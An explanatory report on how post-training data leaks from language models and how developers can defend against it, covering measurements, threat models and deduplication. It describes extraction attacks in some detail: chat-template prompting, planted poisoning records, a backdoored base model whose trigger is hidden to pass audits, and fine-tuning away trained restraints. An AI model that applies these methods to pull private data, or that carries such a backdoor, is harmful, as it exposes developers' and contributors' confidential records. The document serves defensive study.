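# Protecting post-training datasets from extraction: defences, costs and audits

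## What are post-training datasets, and how can a model give them away?

A post-training dataset is the material a developer uses to turn a general language model into a usable product. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a far smaller set of purpose-made material: demonstrations of good answers, comparisons between answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. This material shapes how the finished model follows instructions, reasons and handles unsafe requests. Commercial developers generally keep it private, but the finished model can reproduce parts of it when given the right prompts.

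The Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for its open model OLMo 2, which gives an idea of the sizes involved. The pre-training text takes up 22.4 terabytes. For post-training, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, count about 939,000 demonstrations, 378,000 preference comparisons and 29,900 reinforcement-learning tasks. The boundary between pre-training and post-training is less clear than it used to be, because developers increasingly mix the same kind of targeted data into earlier training.

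### Three kinds of record

A demonstration pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. For example, a developer might hire a housing lawyer to draft a complete letter answering the prompt "My landlord has ignored two letters about a broken boiler. What should I write next?" Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to produce that letter when it receives that prompt.

A preference comparison might contain the same prompt, two candidate letters and a note that the lawyer preferred the one with a deadline for the repair. Developers can use such records to fit a separate reward model, which predicts human judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026),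 an overview for engineers.

A reinforcement-learning task consists of a prompt and a grader. The prompt might be "A borrower takes out £12,000 at 5 per cent simple annual interest for three years. How much interest does she owe?" The stored answer is £1,800, and the grader is a few lines of code that compare it with the model's final number. The task includes no response to imitate, so the model writes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Many commercial tasks are much more elaborate. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe tasks such as fixing a bug in a code repository until its tests pass, or building a pivot table in a working copy of Excel.

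The same interviews help explain why developers guard this material. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so a set of 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Part of that premium presumably compensates the seller for lost customers, but it makes sense for a buyer to pay it only if keeping the tasks from competitors is worth the money. Some developers have moved the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

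The grader and any simulated application run outside the model, so the model's outputs may reveal a task's wording and perhaps its answer, but little of the software around the task. That software can be the expensive part. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the cost of a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000.

### Why training makes a record likelier to come out

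A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model outputs a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes in those probabilities can have a large effect. If each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the model produces the passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which in practice means never. At 0.9 per token, it produces the passage about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.99, more than half the time.

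SFT pushes the probabilities of a response in this direction. Write Q for the prompt, A for the response and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each step moves the weights a little way in the direction that most increases the log-probability of A given Q:

θ′ = θ + η ∇ log P(A | Q; θ)

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∇ denotes the direction of steepest increase. Much of the resulting gain is ordinary learning, which also makes the model better at writing letters for other tenants. Memorisation is the part specific to this record, the model's ability to reproduce it because the developer trained on it.

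The formula contains no term that rewards the model for predicting the prompt. Developers usually mask prompts out of the calculation, so one might expect prompts to be safe. Barbero and colleagues found that models reproduce them anyway, and they offer a mathematical explanation that they describe as speculation. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-probability of the prompt by

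η ∇ log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇ log P(Q; θ)

When the two directions partly agree, their dot product is positive, and a step that improves the answer also makes the question more probable. Such agreement seems plausible for a worked solution, which tends to repeat the numbers and vocabulary of its question. The derivation shows that the effect can occur, but not how much of the observed leakage it explains.

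Reinforcement learning is more puzzling still, because neither the prompt nor any fixed response serves as a target. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model makes several attempts at one task. Each attempt's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right, it gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable, and uses the wording of the task only as context. Even so, Barbero and colleagues found that many task prompts had become more probable after training with a related method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They could not identify the mechanism.

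DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between a preferred response and a rejected one. It can do this by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely, so it affects exact wording less directly than SFT does. Even so, *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation can persist through preference training.

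### The chat template as a cue

The chat template can prompt a model to reproduce a memorised record. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous string, and the template is the set of special tokens that mark which parts come from the user, the assistant or the system (the developer's standing instructions). Each model family has its own template. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) documents templates including Llama 3's, which puts a header with the speaker's role before each message, and Mistral's, which wraps the user's message in a pair of instruction tags. In a normal exchange, the software adds these tokens to the user's message, and the model continues from the point where the assistant's reply should begin.

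These special tokens typically enter training only in the post-training stage. If someone submits the marker that opens a user's turn and leaves the message blank, the model therefore generates a user's prompt like those that followed the marker in training, and often the answer too. An earlier method called Magpie used this technique to generate new training data, and its developers conjectured that some of the output was memorised. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this by comparing outputs with the actual datasets and finding close copies.

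### What counts as a leak

Extraction means recovering training examples from a model, by querying it or by using its weights. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, treats memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs, and notes that some memorised text never appears in those outputs. Output can also match training data without being extraction, as when a chatbot repeats a sentence from its prompt or a short, common phrase recurs by chance. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words.

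That threshold is awkward for post-training data. The interest question above has 21 words, so a model could recite all of it without meeting the threshold. Semantic extraction is a broader category that means recovering an example's content or structure, even if the wording or numbers differ. An output about a man who borrows £15,000 on the same terms would qualify. Barbero and colleagues count the altered question as equivalent to the original because it is about as useful to a rival who wants training material. But coincidence is harder to rule out under this definition, since any textbook on personal finance contains questions of this type.

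Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The attacker already has the text, say the lawyer's letter, and checks whether the model gives it a suspiciously high probability. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* notes that preference data can be vulnerable to such tests in models trained with DPO or PPO. Wang and Luan (2026), in their survey of attacks, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite earlier work that reduces extraction to membership inference. An attacker can generate many candidate texts and keep the ones that a membership test picks out.

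### Four attackers

How much a defence is worth depends on what the attacker can reach.

| Attacker | Access | Defences the attacker can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of released weights | The whole model, including its template and all probabilities | Output filters, query limits, an enforced template, trained refusals |
| User of an interface that returns token probabilities | Generated text and the numbers behind it | None outright, though the numbers can bypass a text filter |
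| User of an interface that returns only text | Generated text | None, unless the developer also offers fine-tuning |
| Contributor of training records | Any of the above, plus a share of the dataset | Potentially an enforced template, by planting a different cue |

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine, where the defences the developer built around the model no longer apply. Refusals trained into the weights remain, but the attacker can train them away. Only what the developer did to the data or the training process before release still offers protection. The weights can also reveal facts about a dataset that no single output would show. *WARP* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's weights to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in its fine-tuning mix, with tests on models as small as GPT-2 Small.

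Attackers need far fewer queries when they can see token probabilities. If a model produces a passage once in 200 attempts, a user who sees only text may need hundreds of queries to find it. If the interface reports probabilities for text that the user supplies, an attacker who already has the passage can get its probability with one query. An output filter has nothing to block in this case because the attacker supplied the text.

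A text-only interface is the hardest to attack. The template trick does not carry over directly, because the service inserts the special tokens itself. A user would have to imitate their effect in ordinary text, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible. Fine-tuning access weakens this protection considerably. Cooper recounts an experiment in which researchers without access to the weights fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface to loosen its trained restraints, then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training data.

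When a developer pools data from many sources, a contributor may be an attacker. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies an attacker who plants records in a shared dataset and later prompts the model by topic, without knowing how other people's records begin. The planted records can make other people's records easier to extract. An attacker could in principle use a cue in ordinary words instead of a template marker, and enforcing the template would then no longer help. Wang and Luan add that poisoned data can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result of training, and it is unusual in that its guarantee holds whatever the other records contain.

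Data can also leak through breaches and contractors, which no training method prevents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a breach at Mercor, a data vendor, may have exposed customers' datasets. The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor.

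### Two aims of protection

A developer may want to keep every individual record secret. This is most pressing when a record is sensitive, for instance if the lawyer's letter contains a real tenant's name and address. The defence then fails if an attacker extracts that one record, even if the other 939,000 stay hidden.

A developer may also want to keep a rival from gaining the abilities that the dataset as a whole gives a model. Barbero and colleagues raise this concern when they argue that a competitive advantage built on secret data is at risk if the model reproduces the data. Individual records hardly matter for this goal. A rival gains little by recovering 100 interest problems out of 10,000, but could gain much of what the developer paid for without recovering any, by training a new model on the finished model's answers (a practice called distillation). Cooper makes a similar distinction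 in copyright, where evidence that a model reproduces a text does not settle whether the output could replace the original in the market.

The two aims call for different measurements. To test secrecy, a developer looks for the most exposed record in the set. Coverage, the share of records that at least one output reproduces under a stated matching rule, is a better measure of how much of the dataset has escaped. But even low coverage doesn't establish what a rival could learn. A developer can test that directly by training a second model on whatever an attacker could collect and measuring how well it performs.

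## How much post-training data has been recovered from models?

Published recovery rates for fine-tuning data range from under 1 per cent to almost 95 per cent of a dataset. Most of the spread comes from what the attacker could do before extraction. In some experiments the attacker only sampled text from a finished model, while in others they had also planted records in the training data or tampered with the model before the developer fine-tuned it. The rates also depend on how many outputs the attacker collected and how closely an output had to match a record.

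Nearly all of these figures come from open models, because researchers can confirm a match only if they have the training data.

### Supervised fine-tuning data from OLMo 2

Barbero and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, which appeared in October 2025 and was presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with only the opening of its chat template: an end-of-text marker, the marker for a user's turn and a line break. They repeated this up to a million times and compared the outputs with all 939,000 SFT records.

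They compared texts in two ways. The older method counts edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and the similarity score is

1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Barbero and colleagues counted two texts as a match if their similarity score was above 0.9, where identical texts score 1. Google had used the same cut-off for its Gemini 2.5 models. By this measure, the rate of memorisation among 100,000 outputs looked negligible.

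The second method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If every vector has length one, the dot product of two vectors measures how similar the texts are, up to a maximum of 1. Barbero and colleagues removed the template markers, embedded each question and answer as a single block, and found the closest SFT record for each of a million outputs. They set the cut-off for a match at 0.95 after reading pairs at various scores. By this measure, the model reproduced a large amount of its training data.

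One of the paper's examples shows why embedding similarity and string matching disagree. The model produced a multiple-choice question asking for the value of y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y, with the correct answer, 5184, as option E. The closest training record asks the same question and also has 5184 as option E, but the other four options contain different numbers and some of the connecting phrases differ. The embedding score is 0.986. The edit score is 0.699, which means the edits amount to about 30 per cent of the longer text. The cut-off allows only 10 per cent, so string matching would classify this output as new.

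The worked solution is better evidence of copying than either score. In the training record, the exponents lost their formatting, so 12³ × 6⁴ appears as "(12)3 x 64". The model's version has the same defect and the same intermediate steps, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Edit scores can be much lower than this. In another output, the model repeated, almost word for word, a question about a man who borrows at 12 per cent simple interest and owes 5,400 rupees in interest after three years. It then gave the answer, 15,000, and stopped, while the training record continues with five options and a line of working. The embedding score is 0.97, but the edit score is 0.43 because every character the model left out counts as an edit. Longer outputs also tended to get lower edit scores, whatever their content.

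From comparisons like these, Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten. They call this estimate conservative, but whether it is depends on what one wants to protect. In one pair scoring above the 0.95 cut-off, both texts are lists of simple equations to solve. They share some odd phrasing, including a line about a teacher and a row of plus signs, but the equations are different. That makes little difference to a rival, but if the numbers had been someone's bank details, the output would have revealed none of them. The tenfold figure is therefore more relevant to the value of a dataset than to the secrecy of its records.

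The scores also need a baseline, because any text will resemble something in a collection of 939,000 records. Barbero and colleagues generated 1,000 outputs from the end-of-text marker alone, and the average best-match score was 0.857. Adding the marker for a user's turn raised it to 0.892, which supports the view that the template draws out post-training data specifically. The high baseline also makes scores in the 0.80s weak evidence of copying. For example, one pair scoring 0.85 shares little beyond a professor, some students and a sum.

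To measure coverage, they reversed the search and looked for each training record's best match among the million outputs. They report the result as a distribution, not as a single percentage of OLMo 2's SFT data recovered. Some records were much more exposed than others, and these tended to resemble material from earlier stages of training or to be one of many versions of the same problem. A one-off record, like the housing lawyer's letter, is presumably safer than a stock arithmetic question, but this is only a tendency and doesn't guarantee that any particular letter is safe.

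The overlap with earlier training also makes it harder to trace a leak's source. If a maths problem appeared in both the pre-training text and the SFT set, the model might have reproduced it without any fine-tuning. But coverage can only rise as an attacker draws more samples, so the coverage measured from a million outputs is a lower bound. The extracted text was also good enough to train another model, a threat that a later section examines.

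An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so an attacker has to start at the beginning of a record. Diffusion language models, a newer kind, start with a text full of blanks and can fill them in any order. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 prompt–response pairs and found that an attacker who already has a response can recover its prompt, so protecting only the start of a record would not be enough for these models.

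### Reinforcement-learning questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero

Barbero and colleagues tested whether reinforcement-learning tasks also leak, using Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its developers trained it with PPO on maths questions, which they published.

This model's template is mostly ordinary English. It describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, gives instructions for laying out the reasoning and the answer, and ends with a line introducing the problem. Barbero and colleagues fed the model this text 100,000 times without adding a problem. The model consistently generated a problem, followed by reasoning and an answer.

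Some of these questions were exact copies of training questions. One was to divide 3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2 by 2 + 3z. The model also gave the answer stored in the dataset, z³ − 2z² + 3z − 17/3. The dataset contains no reasoning, so the model generated the steps in between itself. Barbero and colleagues do not report how many questions were exact copies, so this experiment shows that such leaks happen but not how common they are.

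Reinforcement learning raised the model's probability of generating some of the 142,770 training questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 10⁻⁵. At the higher probability, an attacker who draws 100,000 samples can expect to see a given question about once.

Part of this rise may have little to do with memorisation. Training on competition maths could make a model assign higher probability to all competition maths, including questions that weren't in its training data. Comparing the training questions with similar ones held back from training would separate the two effects. Even so, a general rise in the probability of polynomial questions doesn't easily explain an exact copy with five particular coefficients.

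### Preference comparisons

Barbero and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment covered only the SFT data, not the preference comparisons. The other experiments in this section concern either demonstrations or pre-training text, so the recovery rates in this section may not hold for preference data.

Extraction may give different results for DPO preference data than for demonstrations. The prompt and the preferred response could plausibly be extracted in the same way as a demonstration. The rejected response is less likely to be recovered, because DPO makes it less probable relative to the preferred one, and sampling mostly produces probable text. Even an attacker who found both responses in separate outputs would have to work out that they belonged together and which one was preferred.

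Barbero and colleagues cite earlier research on code-completion models in which reinforcement learning led to less memorisation than ordinary instruction tuning with the same computing budget. This suggests that preference training leaks less data, but the research compared training methods on only one kind of task and doesn't provide a recovery rate for a set of preference comparisons.

### Planted records and text-only access

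An attacker who can't control the chat template may be able to plant records instead. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea's *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* measured how well this works for an attacker who sees only text replies and doesn't know which base model the developer used.

Each planted contribution is a pair of records. The first is an ordinary record, such as an algebra question with its solution. The second has a prompt like "Please provide a question about math, algebra, quadratic equations", with the same question as the response. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to answer a request for a question on a topic with one from its training data. The attacker can then request questions on other topics, and the model sometimes replies with a question that someone else contributed.

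Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion weights on 5,040 legitimate records, once using OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of maths problems, and once using AceReason, which contains maths and programming. They then planted 50, 100 or 200 records and asked each model for questions on a long list of topics, collecting an average of 100 replies per topic. They used a small model of their own to direct more of those queries to promising topics, which improved the results slightly.

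They counted a training question as recovered if at least one reply matched it almost word for word, with an edit score above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct-2 or 0.75 for AceReason. These cut-offs are looser than the 0.9 Barbero and colleagues used. Questions the attacker had contributed didn't count. The table gives the percentage of training questions recovered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, nothing planted | 50 planted | 100 planted | 200 planted |
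|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenMathInstruct-2** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 6.48 | 8.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.79 | 2.77 or 3.18* | 3.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.46 | 1.85 | 3.15 | 4.47 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 2.38 | 8.84 | 8.44 | 11.3 |
| **AceReason** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.90 | 5.85 | 6.07 | 6.86 |
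| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.26 | 1.21 | 5.97 | 5.53 | 6.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.26 | 1.84 | 2.28 | 2.59 | 3.35 |

*Furukawa and Oprea give both figures.

The first column of figures serves as a control. Before fine-tuning, the models produced at most about half a per cent of the questions, either by chance or because the questions had appeared in earlier training data. Fine-tuning alone raised this to between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent, so the models leaked some questions even without an attack on the training data. Adding 50 planted records then raised the number of maths problems recovered from Qwen2.5-14B from about 120 to about 445.

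Planting records had uneven effects. It barely raised the extraction rate for Llama on the maths problems, and planting 50 records slightly lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on AceReason. Rates were higher under a looser test based on meaning. Llama's rate on AceReason, for example, went from 3.8 per cent to 10.1 per cent with 100 planted records.

Sending more queries made a larger difference than planting more records. With 100 planted records and ten times as many queries, Furukawa and Oprea recovered 19.31 per cent of the maths questions from Qwen2.5-7B, or almost 1,000 of the 5,040, compared with 6.48 per cent before. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on the query budget, and an attacker who sends more queries could expect to recover more.

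A larger dataset gave no protection in these tests. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of planted records at 100 while increasing the legitimate ones from 2,500 to 10,000. The recovery rate for Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent, so the number of recovered questions roughly quadrupled. It is not known whether the rate would stay the same in a dataset the size of OLMo 2's, which is almost a hundred times larger.

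The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker could not submit records directly. Some developers save conversations with their chatbot and train on them later, so an attacker can control the prompts while the chatbot writes the responses. For Qwen2.5-14B on the maths problems, the recovery rate was 3.49 per cent with this method and 8.44 per cent with direct submissions. One likely reason for the gap is that the directly submitted questions came from the same source as the rest of the dataset, which is a generous assumption about what an attacker would have.

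These numbers come from models trained on the wording of the prompts as well as the responses. Recovery fell when Furukawa and Oprea trained on responses only, a defence that the next section covers. On Finance Alpaca, a set of short general and financial questions, planting records made both Qwen models leak less. Those questions average only 12 tokens, and the models could already produce many similar ones before fine-tuning, so it is harder to tell memorisation from guesswork.

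### Filtering contributions

A developer who accepts data from the public could try to remove the planted records before training. Furukawa and Oprea tested four filters on a mixture of 100 planted records and 5,040 legitimate maths records. Three were anomaly detectors, programs that learn what typical text in a dataset looks like and flag text that differs. The fourth was a language model instructed to judge whether each record was suitable for training.

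They scored the filters with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are planted) and recall (the share of planted records that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best result was 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. It came from a detector called CVDD that looked only at the responses. CVDD caught 39 per cent of the planted records, but 63 per cent of the records it flagged were legitimate. Most of the other configurations caught no planted records.

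The planted records are hard to spot because they are sensible, well-written maths. CVDD may have done best on responses because a planted response is a question, while most other responses are solutions. The language-model judge caught only 4 per cent, even though it had instructions to reject any record that didn't serve the task of solving maths or programming problems, which arguably covers a request for a new question.

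These were general-purpose filters, and a developer who knew about the attack could write a specific one, such as a rule that removes every prompt asking for a question. That rule would probably work against this exact wording, but an attacker could rephrase the request, and the rule would also remove legitimate records from teachers who want exercises for their classes. Checking the finished model wouldn't reveal much either, because the planted records had little effect on the quality of its answers in most of the tests.

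### A base model with a backdoor

The highest recovery rates come from a much more powerful attacker, the organisation that released the base model. Many companies take a free model from another organisation and fine-tune it on their own data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what would happen if the organisation that released the model tried to obtain that data.

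In one attack, the attacker trains a model before releasing it to obey a special instruction to repeat a training prompt that begins with a given word, using prompts from the model's own training set. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private records. The model still obeys the instruction, but now repeats the company's prompts. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the company's chatbot to collect them, and can find good opening words in public datasets. In the two test sets, the 50 most common opening words covered 88.5 and 96.4 per cent of the prompts.

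With this method, Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 prompts word for word. When they assumed that the attacker knew every opening word in the private dataset, the figure reached 94.9 per cent for a model with 32 billion weights. The backdoor did not measurably harm the model's general abilities.

A company that suspects a backdoor might ask the model to recite its training data and see whether it does so unusually well. Zhang and colleagues showed how to defeat that check by replacing the instruction that triggers the backdoor with a nonsense phrase. The phrase recovered 35.9 per cent of the prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. A plain request recovered 6.2 per cent, close to the 4.6 per cent from a model without a backdoor.

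Furukawa and Oprea used this attack as a baseline and got far lower rates, of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent on their two main datasets. Their own attack beat it for every model, although they controlled only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data, whereas the malicious provider in the baseline controlled the whole base model. The two teams ran the baseline attack under very different conditions, so these rates do not necessarily contradict the 76.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each opening word, while Furukawa and Oprea drew an average of 100 for each cue. The prompts in the later study were also longer, averaging 64 tokens for the maths problems and 170 for AceReason, and long prompts are harder to reproduce.

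Length can't fully explain the difference, because Furukawa and Oprea also ran the backdoor on Finance Alpaca, which Zhang and colleagues had used, and recovered between 1.0 and 5.7 per cent. The difference in sampling is the most obvious remaining cause, and differences in training may have contributed. The comparison is good evidence that planted records are the more efficient attack when queries are limited, but it provides little evidence of what the backdoor can achieve with many queries.

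The backdoor is not a concern for a developer that trains its own base model. Furukawa and Oprea point out that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can reduce the risk by getting the model from a provider it trusts.

### Commercial models

The best-known extraction from a commercial model recovered pre-training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) for about $200 in query fees. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, code and the contact details of dozens of people. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. In a later version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) also report extracting thousands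 of training examples from commercial models.

The 2023 team had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they checked ChatGPT's outputs against nine terabytes of public web text. This check could confirm only passages that were also on the web, so it would have missed any of OpenAI's private demonstrations that ChatGPT reproduced. The experiment showed that training a model to behave as a chat assistant doesn't erase what it has memorised, but it couldn't have measured a leak of post-training data.

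Commercial models have improved since then, but their safeguards do not always prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests from August and September 2025 in which researchers extracted copyrighted books from some of these models. GPT-4.1 was more resistant than others. It required many more attempts and eventually refused to continue, in one case after reproducing about 4 per cent of a book.

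The clearest case of post-training material being recovered from a leading commercial model involves a single document. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss was trying to get Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, to reveal its system message. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) recounts that the model also produced sections of a "soul overview", a long description of the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Weiss eventually recovered about 14,000 tokens.

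Weiss at first suspected that the model had made up the document. He then regenerated one response ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthesis. This suggests that the text was real, but a model can also repeat an invention consistently, especially if the settings leave little room for randomness. Willison waited to write about the document until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was real. Askell wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful" to the original.

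Anthropic responded in January 2026 by publishing the full text as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which it writes that the document plays a crucial role in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the published version at more than 35,000 tokens. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference in length does not show that Weiss had recovered only 40 per cent of it.

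This case shows that a frontier model could reproduce a long text from its post-training accurately enough for the developer to recognise it. The case is weaker evidence about typical post-training datasets. A document that defines the model's whole character probably influenced training far more than any one of several hundred thousand demonstrations, and the model may have been trained on its contents many times and in many forms. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Opus 4.5 would have reproduced individual demonstrations or preference comparisons as readily.

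No one can infer an extraction rate for today's frontier models from the open ones. Larger models seem to leak more, as Nasr and colleagues found within the same model family and Zhang and colleagues found with their backdoor. But in the experiments that extracted fine-tuning data, the open models had at most 32 billion weights, and most of the open models tested had none of the filters and query limits that a commercial service can impose. Measuring coverage for a closed model requires its training records, so for now only its developer can do it.

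## Can deduplication and changes to fine-tuning reduce memorisation?

Deduplication and changes to fine-tuning can reduce memorisation, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but none of these methods guarantees that a particular record will stay hidden. Deduplication removes repeated records before training starts. The other methods change how often the model sees each record, which tokens it learns to predict, which weights training can adjust, or which training stage uses the data. All of them act before the model is released, so they still help when an attacker has its weights. But the evidence comes from particular attacks on particular models, and a better attack may recover more.

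### How a program finds duplicates

The loan question in the first section was "A borrower takes out £12,000 at 5 per cent simple annual interest for three years. How much interest does she owe?" Suppose the dataset also contains a version with £15,000, 4 per cent and six years.

The simplest form of exact deduplication computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each record and deletes any record whose hash has already appeared. Changing a single character changes the hash, so both loan questions survive. A more thorough form looks for shared passages inside records. It takes the text starting at every possible position, sorts these stretches alphabetically so that repeated passages end up next to each other, and removes the long repeats. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that developers often set the minimum length at 50 tokens. The longest passage the two loan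 questions share is only seven words, and even two identical copies of the question would normally be too short for this search to remove.

Fuzzy deduplication looks for texts that are nearly the same. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, describe the standard method, MinHash. The program first splits each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. With three-word shingles, each loan question has 19, and the two questions share 11. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts together:

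J = 11 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.41

Calculating this for every pair of documents would take too long in a large dataset. The program instead applies a hash function to all the shingles in a text and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result is equal to J. Repeating this with, say, 128 hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers. The program then cuts the signature into B bands of R numbers each, and counts two texts as duplicates if at least one band matches completely. The probability of this is

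P = 1 − (1 − Jᴿ)ᴮ

With 16 bands of eight numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 matches more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but the two loan questions match only about 1.2 per cent of the time. A looser setting of 64 bands of two numbers would match almost every pair like the loan questions, but it would also match 47 per cent of pairs with a similarity of just 0.1.

Replacing every number with the same placeholder before comparing the texts works better for templated problems. The two loan questions then become identical. This doesn't help if the wording also changes, for instance to "Priya lends her brother £900 and charges him 3 per cent a year."

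Embedding-based deduplication can handle that case by deleting one of any two records whose embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold. In the OLMo 2 experiment, two lists of different equations scored above 0.95, so this method would probably catch the loan questions too.

| Method | Identical copy of the loan question | New numbers | New numbers and new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of whole records | Caught | Missed | Missed |
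| Exact match of 50-token passages | Missed, because the question is too short | Missed | Missed |
| MinHash, 16 bands of eight | Caught | Caught about once in 80 pairs | Almost always missed |
| MinHash with numbers replaced | Caught | Caught | Usually missed |
| Embeddings | Caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |

### Repetition and near-repetition

Most of the evidence for deduplication comes from pre-training. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages from pre-training text reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026). In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues found that models very rarely generated a sequence that occurred only once in the training data, and that doubling the number of copies more than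 doubled how often the models generated it. One possible reason is that a small rise in the probability of each token compounds over a whole passage, as the product formula in the first section shows.

Near-duplicates matter almost as much as exact duplicates. Shilov and colleagues generated 100 artificial 100-token passages and inserted ten copies of each into a separate book. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the 100 books for one pass, then tested whether its probabilities distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never seen. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training passage as more familiar than a randomly chosen new one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

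Ten identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. When the team replaced four tokens in each of the other nine copies, the AUC fell only to 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, about a third of the passage, it was still 0.68. Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to get the copies past a filter for exact matches of 50 tokens. A later version of the research appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. Its main result, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), is that near-duplicates with 10 per cent of their text changed keep 60 to 80 per cent of the effect of exact copies. The second loan question changes three words out of 21, or 14 per cent.

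These experiments used membership inference, so they don't show how much more text an attacker could extract. Near-duplicates also presumably don't expose every part of a record equally. A thousand versions of the loan question reinforce the same phrases, but few of them contain the figure £12,000. If a dataset contains many letters built on one template, the repetition makes the shared wording easier to memorise but has much less effect on a tenant's address that occurs in only one letter. Removing near-duplicates may therefore protect a dataset's value more than it protects the secrecy of its rarest details.

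### Why deduplication does less for post-training data

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, for example, trained its models for three passes. With three passes, a model trains on each record three times even if the dataset contains only one copy, and deduplication can't remove those repetitions.

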